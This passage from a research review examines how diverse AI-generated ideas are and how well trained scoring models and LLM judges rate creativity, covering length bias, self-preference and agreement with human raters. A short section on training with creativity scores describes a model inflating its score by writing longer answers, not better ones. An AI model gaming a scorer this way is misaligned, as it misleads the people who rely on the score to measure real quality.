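Dong and Yakura's experiment separates ideas from wording more directly. In March 2026 they asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as a boring class, each with a short explanation. One group wrote alone, a second received complete suggestions from GPT-4o, and a third thought of their own metaphors and got help only with the explanation. The second group's metaphors were the most alike, while the third group's were about as diverse as those of people without AI. When the researchers included the explanations in the calculation,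 the third group's advantage over the second disappeared because the polished explanations were more uniform.

A similarity score also needs a baseline. In 2025 Liwei Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind" after asking 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor involving time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that the study measured convergence mainly against pairs of answers to unrelated questions, which have a similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher. In the original data, answers to the same question with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

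Accounting for this objection reduces the effect but does not remove it. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-question pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. When Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Among answers that offered a single metaphor, the effective number of ideas was 1.86, close to set A's 1.65. The models did not form two clusters, but only because one idea dominated.

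We don't know whether people would give more varied answers to this question, since time as a river is also one of the oldest human metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. The product study and Wenger and Kenett's study both have human answers to the same questions the models were given. The human answers in the product study are especially trustworthy because students wrote them in 2021.

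### Prompts, sampling settings and mixed models

Low diversity comes partly from how people use a model. Terwiesch and colleagues repeated the product task with other models, the newest from February 2025, and with other ways of prompting. The table shows the diversity (1 minus average similarity) of 100 ideas from each source.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
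| GPT-4o, playing random student characters | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, standard prompt, temperature 0 | 0.618 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per separate chat | 0.452 |

The last row is the closest to ordinary use, where many people ask the same question in new chats. GPT-4o's answers were far less diverse this way than when it wrote long lists, probably because in a list it can avoid repeating itself. Asking for bolder ideas made the answers less diverse, as GPT-4o kept adding scents to the products. Characters such as a nursing student on night shifts increased diversity a lot, but outlandish ones such as a Mars colonist worked no better.

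Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, went further by having a program search for characters as different from one another as possible. Using these characters, the model Gemma-4-31B-it gave answers to the Alternate Uses Task that were 78.8% more diverse than with a plain prompt, and 98.5% of the answers were valid. The 78.8% gain compares the model with itself, so it doesn't measure how close the model came to people in diversity.

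Better prompting can also raise a similarity-based score without producing many new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers spread in almost three times as many directions on the embedding map, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Dong and Yakura had models imitate each of their 644 writers, using details such as age, education and first language. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75% of the diversity of people who wrote without AI. Raising GPT-4o mini's temperature to 2 made its writing more diverse, but about one word in seven was then gibberish.

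Mixing models from several companies looks like the simplest remedy, since the mixed pool in the table was statistically indistinguishable from the students' ideas, but it may be getting less effective. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For a broader set of everyday requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

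This is compatible with Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that several newer models gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, because a model's own ideas can become more varied while overlapping more with those of other models. But the 2026 study treated each model's whole list of uses as one text and did not control for length, so some of the trend could come from changes in how models format their lists.

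### One good idea or many

Low diversity may not matter to one person who needs one idea. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that a company developing a product cares about its best idea and can discard the rest. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas in their study despite its lack of variety. Student ideas that differed more from anything GPT-4 proposed also tended to attract fewer buyers, so much of the extra diversity consisted of products that few people wanted.

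Diversity matters more when many people ask for ideas. If a hundred entrepreneurs each receive the same excellent idea for a laptop stand, they will all compete to sell it, and nobody will work on the alternatives. Diversity also protects against errors in the ratings. Purchase intentions are a guess about what will sell, and if that guess is too high for the laptop stand, all hundred entrepreneurs will sell less than expected.

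Dong and Yakura's data show why people may still use AI in ways that make a group's metaphors less diverse. With GPT-4o's suggestions, native English speakers scored about 5 points higher out of 100 on novelty and surprise, and both native and non-native speakers scored about 3 to 4 points higher on aptness and explanation. The novelty gains were largest for the weakest metaphors. Using AI only for the explanation kept the metaphors diverse but did not clearly improve non-native speakers' ratings, so they had little reason to choose this method. Without AI, their metaphors had been more diverse than those of native speakers.

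## Scoring models trained on human ratings

A few hundred people can produce thousands of ideas, which take weeks to rate by hand. Semantic distance is fast to compute but matches human ratings only loosely. To try to combine speed with human judgment, researchers have trained language models, called scoring models, on past human ratings to predict the rating a panel would give a new answer. Some researchers now use these models to compare people with AI, although the models were trained only on people's answers.

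### How researchers build a scoring model

These models are trained on answers that people have already rated. According to Domanti and colleagues, two models for the Alternate Uses Task differ mainly in the size and language of their training data. OCSAI (Open Creativity Scoring with Artificial Intelligence) was trained on 27,217 answers from nine datasets, and CLAUS (Cross-Lingual Alternate Uses Scoring) on 136,621 answers in 12 languages. Because raters in different studies vary in strictness, CLAUS's developers first adjusted the ratings to account for this.

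The developers then take a language model that already handles ordinary text and continue its training on the rated answers, which is called fine-tuning. Suppose raters gave "doorstop", as a use for a brick, an average of 1.3, and "grind it up for paint" 3.7. At the start, the model might predict 2.5 and 2.6. A common way to measure the error is to square each miss and take the average:

((2.5 − 1.3)² + (2.6 − 3.7)²) / 2 = (1.44 + 1.21) / 2 ≈ 1.33

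The training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce this error, then moves on to other answers. Training CLAUS took 52,500 such steps, with 16 answers in each. The model is given no rule for what makes a use original, so it picks up whatever features of the text went with high ratings, whether or not they relate to originality.

Finally, the developers test the model on answers it has not seen. For CLAUS, they used 70% of the answers for training, 10% to choose between settings and 20% for the final test.

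CLAUS gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, while OCSAI writes a score from 1 to 5. OCSAI's scores cluster on a few values. When Saretzki and colleagues ran it on German answers, 37.8% of the scores were exactly 2.3. CLAUS's scores fall in a narrow band, as one would expect from a model trained to keep squared errors small, because a guess near the average is safest when an answer is hard to judge. Half a point on one scale can therefore mean something quite different from half a point on the other.

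### Agreement with raters on human answers

The Open Creativity Scoring website, where OCSAI is available, lists the model's correlation with human raters as up to 0.81. Domanti and colleagues report a correlation of 0.20 for semantic distance. On its test answers, CLAUS had correlations of 0.65 to 0.77 in ten of its languages and lower ones in Arabic and Hebrew, which had the fewest answers. Its correlation in German was 0.77, compared with 0.41 for semantic distance.

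Those tests were fairly easy because the test answers came from the same collections as the training answers. They concerned the same objects, and the same raters had often marked them. Saretzki and colleagues tried the models on 48,507 answers from eight German studies, and the agreement was lower. They also tested GPT-4, which had not been trained on creativity ratings and worked from a short written instruction.

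| Scorer | Correlation with raters, all German answers | Lowest and highest for a single study |
|---|---|---|
| OCSAI 1.6 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.79 |
| GPT-4, no special training | 0.55 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
| CLAUS | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

CLAUS's 0.46 is only slightly better than semantic distance's 0.41, and the two figures come from different sets of answers. OCSAI did better, probably in part because version 1.6 starts from GPT-4o mini, a much more capable model than the one underneath CLAUS. The 0.81 is for an earlier version of OCSAI built on GPT-3. OCSAI's correlation with the raters also varied with the object. It was 0.91 for a brick in one study and 0.43 for car tyres in another.

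Some of the shortfall comes from error in the raters' averages, which no scorer can predict. If a panel's average has a reliability of 0.79, even a perfect measure of originality would correlate with it at only √0.79, or 0.89. The German panels' reliabilities ran from 0.79 to 0.90, so the maximum expected correlation was between 0.89 and 0.95, and OCSAI was still well short of that.

It may be fairer to compare a scoring model with a single rater. In the five studies that had at least three raters, Saretzki and colleagues calculated how closely each rater's marks followed the combined marks of all the raters. The human raters averaged 0.74 and OCSAI averaged 0.80. OCSAI was the best rater in two of the five studies and the worst in one. Saretzki and colleagues conclude that a scoring model could replace one person on a panel but not the whole panel.

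They also found that scores could change over time and with the number of answers they submitted at once. Companies update commercial models without notice, so a researcher who repeats an analysis a year later may get different numbers. A formula with published settings doesn't have this problem.

### What the models respond to

High agreement with human raters does not show which features of an answer produce a model's score. *An Explainable AI Analysis of Automated Creativity Scoring Models* (Geniblazo and Laverghetta, 2026) examines four related models that score design ideas, short stories, solutions to problems and scientific thinking. It estimates how much each word, or piece of a word, raises or lowers the score. In all four models, correctly spelled words added more than misspelled ones, and semantically unusual words tended to have more influence. These are associations, and the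 analysis did not control for the length of the answers. But if the pattern holds, a chatbot has an advantage unrelated to its ideas, because it rarely misspells a word.

Length is a more serious worry. Human raters tend to give longer answers higher marks, so a model trained on those marks can learn to score longer answers as more original. This works tolerably well when all the answers come from people, who usually write a few words. But a chatbot's answer may be several times longer than most of the training answers, far outside the range where anyone has checked the model's scores. CLAUS's developers also warned when they released it that its scores for AI answers might be inaccurate, because its models were trained only on human answers.

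### The same answers scored by people and by three models

Domanti and colleagues tested this on the uses for a shoe and a fork from their earlier experiment, all written in Italian. Of the 4,813 valid answers, GPT-4o had written 3,548 and the 81 students 1,265. Two university students, trained until they agreed closely with expert raters, had already marked the answers without knowing who wrote them. In December 2025 the researchers had OCSAI 1.6, CLAUS and GPT-4o itself score the same answers. GPT-4o had no training on ratings and worked from the human raters' instructions, so it counts as an AI judge, which the next section covers.

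They then repeated the automatic scoring with the detail removed from the answers, an idea they took from *Generative artificial intelligence models outperform students on divergent and convergent thinking assessments* (Arora, Thabane and colleagues, 2025). One AI answer in that study was to turn a shoe into a "Portable Zen Garden", with a description of the sand, the pebbles and a rake made of toothpicks. Trimmed to its core idea, the answer is just the name.

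The table shows average scores, converted to a scale from 1 to 5. Domanti and colleagues again split the students into a less original half and a more original half. The last column compares GPT-4o with the midpoint of the two halves' averages, which is roughly the average for all the students.

| Rater | Text scored | GPT-4o | Less original students | More original students | GPT-4o's lead over all students |
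|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Full answer | 1.99 | 1.96 | 2.11 | −0.05 |
| OCSAI | Full answer | 2.87 | 2.62 | 2.70 | +0.21 |
| OCSAI | Core idea | 2.77 | 2.46 | 2.80 | +0.14 |
| CLAUS | Full answer | 3.31 | 2.96 | 3.09 | +0.29 |
| CLAUS | Core idea | 3.02 | 2.95 | 3.10 | about 0 |
| GPT-4o | Full answer | 3.49 | 2.37 | 3.07 | +0.77 |
| GPT-4o | Core idea | 2.06 | 2.04 | 2.78 | −0.35 |

Human raters scored the more original students higher than GPT-4o. When scoring full answers, all three automatic raters scored GPT-4o higher than both groups of students. When scoring only the core ideas, they scored the more original students higher than GPT-4o, though for OCSAI the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). GPT-4o's scores for its own answers fell by 1.43 points, by far the largest drop. On full answers, CLAUS scored GPT-4o only 0.22 higher than the more original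 students, but CLAUS's scores vary so little that this is about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-4o as a rater and 0.3 for OCSAI.

The correlations changed with the mix of authors too. Domanti and colleagues give the comparison with people for OCSAI only.

| Pair of raters | All answers | Students' answers only | GPT-4o's answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and OCSAI | 0.28 | 0.59 | – |
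| OCSAI and CLAUS | 0.61 | – | 0.62 |
| OCSAI and GPT-4o | 0.61 | – | 0.38 |
| CLAUS and GPT-4o | 0.77 | – | 0.49 |

On the students' answers alone, OCSAI agreed with people about as well as it had in the German studies. When GPT-4o's answers were included, OCSAI's scores and the human ratings shared less than a tenth of their variation. A published correlation of 0.6 or 0.8 on human answers is therefore of little use for predicting how well the same tool will work in a comparison with AI. The automatic raters also agreed with one another much better than OCSAI agreed with people, so getting the same result from a second scoring model is only weak support for the first.

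### Weak points in that study

The human ratings again place GPT-4o between the two groups of students largely because the researchers sorted the students by the same scores they were comparing. They also repeated the sorting for each automatic rater, using that rater's own scores, so the "more original students" in the OCSAI rows are not necessarily the same people as in the CLAUS rows. This sorting favours the more original students, which makes it more striking that GPT-4o still beat them on the full answers and less surprising that they beat GPT-4o on the core ideas.

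The last column of the means table does not depend on the split. Human raters scored GPT-4o and the students almost equally. OCSAI favoured GPT-4o, by a smaller margin after the answers were trimmed. CLAUS favoured GPT-4o only before trimming. GPT-4o as a rater strongly favoured its own answers before trimming and the students' answers afterwards. The claim that "the bias disappears when the answers are trimmed" is therefore about right for CLAUS, too strong for OCSAI and too weak for GPT-4o as a rater.

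A second difficulty is that the human raters hardly used their scale, giving 94% of the answers exactly 2. Any comparison of originality based on their scores therefore depends on the other 290 or so of the 4,813 answers. Scores between 4 and 5 went to 13 answers by students and 6 by GPT-4o, or about one student answer in 100 and one GPT-4o answer in 600. This suggests that the students had more of the rare excellent ideas, but 19 answers is a small number to weigh against three automatic raters. The low correlation of 0.28 between OCSAI and the human scores is also partly due to how little the human scores vary.

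The two raters' intraclass correlation was high, at 0.93, but the paper doesn't specify whether it was calculated on single answers or on each participant's average, or whether it describes one rater or the average of the two. If it describes the average of the two, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.87 for one rater, compared with 0.55 to 0.75 in the German studies. A high figure is much easier to reach with participants' averages, because the errors on some 40 answers from the same chat largely cancel out. For single answers, 0.93 would mean that the two raters almost always picked out the same 6% of answers as something other than a 2, which intensive training could produce.

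People did not rate the core ideas either, so the study shows that trimming changes the automatic raters' scores, but not whether it brings them closer to human ratings of the same trimmed text. Without the explanation, people might also have rated "Portable Zen Garden" lower, or they might have rated it higher.

Repeated ideas may also explain the disagreement, and this explanation has little to do with bias. Raters were told to consider how uncommon an idea was within the sample. GPT-4o wrote almost three quarters of the sample, and models tend to repeat their ideas from one chat to the next. The answers were in alphabetical order, which puts many repeats side by side. A rater who had just read nine answers that proposed using a shoe as a planter would have had good reason to mark down the tenth. OCSAI and CLAUS score each answer separately, so the tenth would get the same score as the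 first. If raters did mark down repeats, the automatic scores were too high for GPT-4o both because they didn't account for repetition and because they rewarded length. Domanti and colleagues could check this by having people rate one copy of each idea.

The pattern has been called a self-preference bias, meaning that AI raters favour AI-made work. The name fits when GPT-4o marks its own answers. But CLAUS, which gave GPT-4o the largest lead relative to the spread of its scores, is built on XLM-RoBERTa, an older model from a different developer, so it can't be favouring its own writing. A general preference for long, polished, well-spelled text better explains the CLAUS result, and also explains why trimming made such a difference.

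### Length and style in other studies

Earlier evidence that length misleads OCSAI came from an experiment by Min Tang and colleagues with 202 German university students, according to BGR's *Two Humans Are More Creative Than One Human With ChatGPT, Study Shows*. OCSAI gave higher originality scores to students who worked with ChatGPT than to pairs of students, but human raters did not. The answers written with ChatGPT were longer. When Tang and colleagues controlled for length in characters, ChatGPT's advantage disappeared, according to PsyPost's *Humans still beat AI at one key creative task, new study finds*, or was significantly reduced, according to Domanti and colleagues. Either way, much of the advantage came from length, an effect Tang's team named "elaboration bias". In the Penn State experiment with pairs, a similar advantage for GPT-4o also disappeared once the researchers accounted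 for length.

Rewriting the answers avoids the problem that few human and AI answers are similar in length. Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban, in *AI is Misled by GenAI* (2025), took answers from seven language models on a modified Alternate Uses Task and reworded them more concisely, keeping the core ideas. They used OCSAI, CLAUS and two semantic-distance tools to compare both versions with answers from 30 people.

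| | AI answers as written | AI answers reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AI lead in originality (median d) | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| Human lead in variability (median d) | 0.85 | 0.57 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI score was higher than about 93% of human scores before the rewording and about 79% after it. Style accounted for a little under half of the AI lead. The rest could be real originality or a scoring bias that rewording doesn't remove, such as a preference for the kinds of ideas language models have. All four scorers were automatic, so the study can't separate the two.

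Arora and colleagues still found an AI lead after cutting the AI answers to their core ideas. They compared 46 people with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0, and OCSAI scored both the typical and the best AI ideas significantly higher than the human ones. Domanti and colleagues contrast this with the result from Tang's team. Arora's result is compatible with Domanti's data, because Arora's team compared AI with all the people together, and in Domanti's data OCSAI also scored GPT-4o's core ideas higher than those of the students taken as a whole. Both studies suggest that OCSAI scores trimmed AI ideas somewhat higher than the average person's ideas. Readers might not do the same, and Arora and colleagues themselves question whether current tests are appropriate for measuring AI's creativity.

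Trimming can also remove detail that makes an idea work. A more informative experiment would trim the AI answers, have a model expand the students' answers into the same chatty format, and have both people and scoring models rate the original and edited versions of both. If OCSAI's scores for the students' answers rose after the expansion and the human ratings did not, that would be strong evidence of length bias.

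### Comparisons that mix two scorers

Some comparisons of AI and human creativity are flawed because different scorers rated the two sets of answers. *A Systematic Assessment of OpenAI o1-Preview for Higher Order Thinking in Education* (2024) used OCSAI to score the uses that OpenAI's o1-preview model suggested for a paperclip, a brick and a can. The human benchmark in the related paper *Comparative evaluation of OpenAI O1 and human performance in higher order cognition* is an average of 1.74 out of 5, which trained experts gave university students in a separate study. Any gap between the two scores therefore reflects the change of scorer as well as who wrote the answers. Changing the scorer can have a large effect. In Domanti's data, people gave the students' full answers an average of about 2.0, while OCSAI gave the same answers about 2.7, a difference of more than 0.6 points.

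*A Comparative Approach to Assessing Linguistic Creativity of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids that problem by using OCSAI to score both the models and the people. Both groups gave the same number of answers, totaling 2,010 words for the models and 1,894 for the people, so length could not have distorted the result much. The doubt about scoring AI text with a model trained on human answers remains. The study also paired up each participant's answers and had OCSAI score the pairs as a stand-in for flexibility, a task that its training on single rated answers did not prepare it for.

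### Using creativity scores to train models

A creativity score matters more when it is used to train a model. Direct preference optimization, a common training method, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better, to make the model more likely to write answers like the better one. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) extends this method with a weighted combination of signals for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality. The researchers tested it with MuCE, a large dataset of human preferences between answers to creative tasks in several languages.

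A model trained to maximize a score that favors length could raise its score by writing more, without having better ideas. Combining several signals gives some protection, since random words might score well on novelty and surprise but should score badly on quality. This protection fails when all the signals share a weakness, such as a bias toward fluent, detailed prose. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of a self-reinforcing loop in which models score other models and mark down human writing.

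Training a model on a score also makes that score unreliable for testing the model. The score should rise whether the model's ideas improve or it has only learned what the scorer rewards, so new human ratings are needed to check the result, ideally on answers of matched length.

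## General-purpose language models as judges of creativity

Researchers can also give a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT written instructions for rating creative work. Unlike the scoring models in the previous section, these models are not specially trained on human ratings of the task, so a single model can rate sketches, stories and uses for a brick. Its ratings depend heavily on how the researcher sets it up.

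### Setting up an AI judge

The prompt usually starts with a role and a description of the work. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) told six models that they were evaluating drawings by people in research studies, who were not necessarily artists. The prompt asked them to focus on the originality of the idea instead of artistic quality. It labelled every point on a scale from 1 ("Not at all creative") to 5 ("Extremely creative"), told the models to use the entire scale and asked for a single number.

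Researchers also decide whether to define creativity for the model. In *Do LLMs Agree on the Creativity Evaluation of Alternative Uses?*, Al Rabeyah, Góes and colleagues told four models that a more creative use is unexpected but still practical. In *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence*, Addis, Attanasi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 only a scale from 1 to 10, because their human judges had also worked without a definition. A definition makes the marks easier to interpret, but giving the model the same instructions as the human judges makes it easier to compare their marks.

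Asking about one quality per prompt is safer. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had AI judges rate short Persian literary texts for originality, elaboration and fluency, which here meant the variety of ideas in a text. When the researchers asked about all three in one prompt, the scores correlated at only 0.54 to 0.67 with those the same models gave when asked about each separately. Rewording the questions changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores even more. For the same texts and criteria, its scores before and after the rewording correlated at 0.33 for fluency and 0.36 for elaboration.

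Researchers also choose how many works to put in one prompt. Orwig and Beaty gave their models one image at a time, while Addis and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten works at once. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) sent ideas in batches of 25 and reshuffled them for each of five runs, so that an idea's position or neighbours would not skew its score.

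Researchers call a prompt without rated examples "zero-shot" and one with a few of them "few-shot". Examples sometimes help. Orwig and Beaty cite a 2023 study in which examples raised GPT-4's correlation with human ratings of alternate uses from 0.53 to 0.66. But when Modarres and colleagues added examples to their prompts, agreement with people generally fell. Asking a model to reason before it answers did not help with images. Across three models and two sets of images, Orwig and Beaty found that it changed the correlation with human ratings by between −0.075 and +0.012.

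A model's scores can vary even when the prompt is identical, so researchers often set the temperature to 0, average several runs, or both. Addis and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the same drawings, arithmetic solutions and stories 20 times in new chats. They measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of the average of several raters.

| Task | 20 ChatGPT runs | Four human judges | One ChatGPT run (estimate) | One human judge (estimate) |
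|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 0.996 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Arithmetic | 0.977 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Story | 0.999 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.29 |

An average of 20 runs is more stable than an average of four people, so the last two columns apply the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse. ChatGPT was still more consistent, but this is only the consistency of one rater marking the same work 20 times.

### Extra rater, first screen or only judge

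How accurate an AI judge needs to be depends on how it is used. When it is added to a panel of human raters, their scores dilute its errors. If it scores AI stories one point too high, the average of four people and one AI rises by only 0.2 points.

An AI judge can serve as a first screen, removing weak ideas so that people have fewer to read. The main risk is that it discards a good idea, which nobody will then see. Suppose an AI judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with a panel's, and both follow a bell curve. A company that discards the half with the lowest AI scores will lose about one in six of the ideas that the panel would have put in its top tenth. If the company keeps only the AI's top tenth, it will lose about two thirds of the panel's top ideas. A cautious screen can therefore halve the reading while losing relatively few of the best ideas, but using a strict screen is close to letting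 the AI choose.

In *Evaluating creative output with generative artificial intelligence* (2025), Kranzle and Sharratt found that GPT-4 reached only moderate agreement with experts, and only when the prompt included an evaluation framework and examples from across the scale. They also warn companies about privacy, because screening ideas with an outside provider's model means sending that provider unreleased ideas.

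When an AI is the only judge, its errors carry over directly into the results. Researchers then need evidence that it is accurate for every kind of work they compare, but few studies provide this.

### Which standards the models apply

Lyu and colleagues examined what AI judges treat as creative. They took 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity, including rarity, feasibility, artistry and whether a product has a prestigious brand. They asked six models to rate, from 1 to 7, how important each standard is to a product's creativity, and repeated each question 100 times.

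The researchers report that the models used 17 of the 26 standards on average. That figure counts every standard whose average importance was above 4, the midpoint. Lyu and colleagues describe a stricter rule that requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the midpoint, and only 11 standards meet it according to their published intervals. The intervals are wide because they reflect differences among only six models.

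The list also favours people because it includes only standards that people use. A model could match people or fall short of them, but the test could not detect a standard that only models use.

The top three standards were whether a product shifts a paradigm, has potential and is a breakthrough, all with averages above 6.5. Feasibility averaged 3.35 and brand prestige 1.70. The models' stated criteria therefore lean towards originality and give less weight to usefulness, the other half of the standard definition of creativity.

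In the second study, 293 people proposed 1,103 ideas for solving workplace problems and saving water. Three trained raters and the six models scored every idea from 1 to 7.

| Model | Standards used, out of 26 | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20 | 0.52 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 20 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14 | 0.46 |
| ERNIE 3.5-8K | 14 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 0.41 |
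| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 | 0.41 |
| Average of all six | 17 | 0.50 |

The average human rating has a reliability of 0.71, so the highest correlation to expect between it and a model's ratings is about 0.84. The models' correlation of 0.50 shows moderate agreement, with plenty of room for improvement.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that models with broader standards track human judgment better. The order in the table fits that conclusion, but it covers only six models, and they differ in much more than their standards. Several are also small, cheap versions of their developers' models, so stronger ones may agree with people more closely. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers about what matters may not reflect how it marks actual ideas.

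The third study tested one difference between people and models directly. The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, then made versions that each added one sentence about the product's brand, mass-market appeal, fashionability, social approval or credibility. Each of 1,195 people rated one description, and the six models rated all of them.

The extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 points on average and the models' by 0.01. Among people, fashionability had the largest effect (0.33), followed by brand prestige (0.29) and mass-market appeal (0.16). People and models did not differ significantly for social approval and credibility.

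This shows that the models differ from people, but not that they are worse. Being fashionable does not make a lamp more original, so a judge who ignores fashion may be closer to the standard definition of creativity. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this could help in the early screening of research proposals, where an applicant's status should not count. It is a drawback if the aim is to predict which products the public will find creative.

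### Drawings and images

Models can now rate both text and pictures, but their ratings of pictures agree less reliably with people's. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez‐Martin and colleagues (2026) asked 27 visual artists and 26 other people to look at abstract shapes, imagine what they could become and draw one of their ideas. A version of the image model Stable Diffusion, adjusted to imitate these drawings, started from the same shapes. Its prompt included a participant's idea, such as a whale or a camping tent, for about half of its drawings and no idea for the rest.

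The final set had 1,000 drawings. The researchers recruited 255 people, who each rated 120 drawings without knowing where they came from. The participants rated liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and curiosity from 1 to 7, and the researchers combined these ratings into one creativity score. The artists' drawings scored highest, followed by the other people's drawings. The AI drawings based on human ideas scored slightly lower than the other people's, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The AI drawings without a human idea scored lowest.

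GPT-4o rated every drawing 30 times with the same instructions. Its marks correlated only weakly with people's, from 0.13 for originality to 0.44 for aesthetics. It gave all four groups higher marks than people did, especially the AI drawings, and its marks for human and AI work did not differ significantly overall. It gave lower marks only to the AI drawings made without a human idea.

The researchers then added four example drawings to each prompt, one from each group, along with a human rating for each drawing. The correlations rose to between 0.57 and 0.68, and GPT-4o's average ratings put the four groups in the same order as the average human ratings.

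That improvement does not show that examples make GPT-4o a better judge of creativity, because every prompt contained one example from each group and therefore a hint about how people rated that group. GPT-4o could have learned from the examples that people liked the artists' style and disliked the weaker AI drawings, then applied this to similar-looking work. To show that examples improve its judgment, the researchers would need to test it on a kind of drawing that the examples did not include.

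Orwig and Beaty tested newer models without giving them any examples. They used 992 images that DALL-E 3 made from people's prompts and 1,500 sketches in which people turned an incomplete shape into a drawing. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | AI images | Human sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | 2.39 | 2.95 |
| Average rating, lowest to highest of six models | 2.67 to 3.63 | 1.79 to 2.19 |
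| Correlation with human ratings, lowest to highest | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.29 to 0.68 |

Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.68 on both the AI images and the sketches, while GPT-5.4 Mini reached 0.61 on the AI images but only 0.29 on the sketches. Most of the models did much better than GPT-4o did when it rated drawings unaided. However, all six models rated the AI images higher than people did and the sketches lower.

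A preference for polish could explain both errors. The prompt for the sketches told the models to ignore artistic quality, but they may have given sparse pencil drawings lower scores for it anyway. Their written reasoning is consistent with this. When a larger share of a model's sentences was about visual quality, its scores tended to be higher relative to people's, especially for the AI images.

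Part of the agreement also came from how detailed the sketches were. People rated more detailed sketches higher, and a count of the edges in each image correlated with their ratings at 0.64. After Orwig and Beaty removed this effect, Gemini 3 Flash's correlation with human ratings of the sketches fell to 0.56 and GPT-5.4 Mini's to 0.17.

The models did not need to recognise what a sketch showed to agree with people's marks. The three that wrote out their reasoning identified the object about 65% of the time, but their marks agreed with people's almost as well when they got it wrong (0.43) as when they got it right (0.49). Agreement was highest, at 0.55, for 82 sketches that people could not identify either. Orwig and Beaty suggest that people and models both rely on general visual features in such cases. This is plausible, and it would mean that a model can correlate well with people by judging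 how a drawing looks instead of the idea behind it.

The AI images and sketches differ in many ways besides who made them, including colour, detail and the instructions to the raters, so the errors don't prove that the models favour AI work as such. GPT-4o also rated people's pencil drawings generously in Rondini and colleagues' study, so not every model rates simple pictures harshly.

### Agreement among AI judges

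AI judges often agree more with one another than with people. Al Rabeyah and colleagues had four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) write 300 uses for five objects, and each model judged all 300. The models' judgments correlated with one another at 0.77 to 0.87 on average, and no model favoured its own answers.

The test was easy. A third of the uses were deliberately ordinary, such as applying makeup with a cotton swab. Another third, which included soundproofing the wheels of a model train, came from a long prompt and four rounds of pressure such as "Really? Is this the best you can do?" The researchers also calculated the correlations on 12 averages of five uses each, which removes much of the disagreement about single answers.

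The benchmark had no human raters. It assumed that the prompts designed to produce more creative uses had worked, and the most demanding of them contained almost the same definition of creativity as the rating prompt. The high correlations therefore show that the models recognised how creative each prompt was meant to make the answers, but not whether people would have preferred the same uses. Because AI wrote every answer, the study could not detect a general preference for AI writing over human writing.

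If AI judges make similar mistakes, combining them helps less than adding more people to a panel. Six judges that share 80% of the variation in their errors count as 1.2 independent judges, by the effective-number formula used earlier for repeated runs (6 / (1 + 5 × 0.8)). In Lyu and colleagues' study, the average of six models (0.50) did slightly worse than GPT-4.1 mini alone (0.52). Modarres and colleagues tried majority votes and a debate in which models could revise their marks after reading one another's, but neither consistently improved agreement with people.

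### Testing whether an AI can replace a human rater

As with scoring models, an AI judge's correlation with the average human rating is more informative when compared with a single human rater's correlation with that average. To test whether an AI can replace a rater, researchers can leave that rater out, average the others' scores, and check whether the AI's scores agree with that average as well as the omitted rater's do.

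In an invented example, three people and an AI rate five stories from 1 to 5.

| Story | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

To test the AI as a replacement for rater 3, we average the scores of raters 1 and 2 for each story, which gives 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4.5 and 4.5. Rater 3's scores correlate with these averages at 0.63, and the AI's at 0.79. We then repeat the test for the other two raters.

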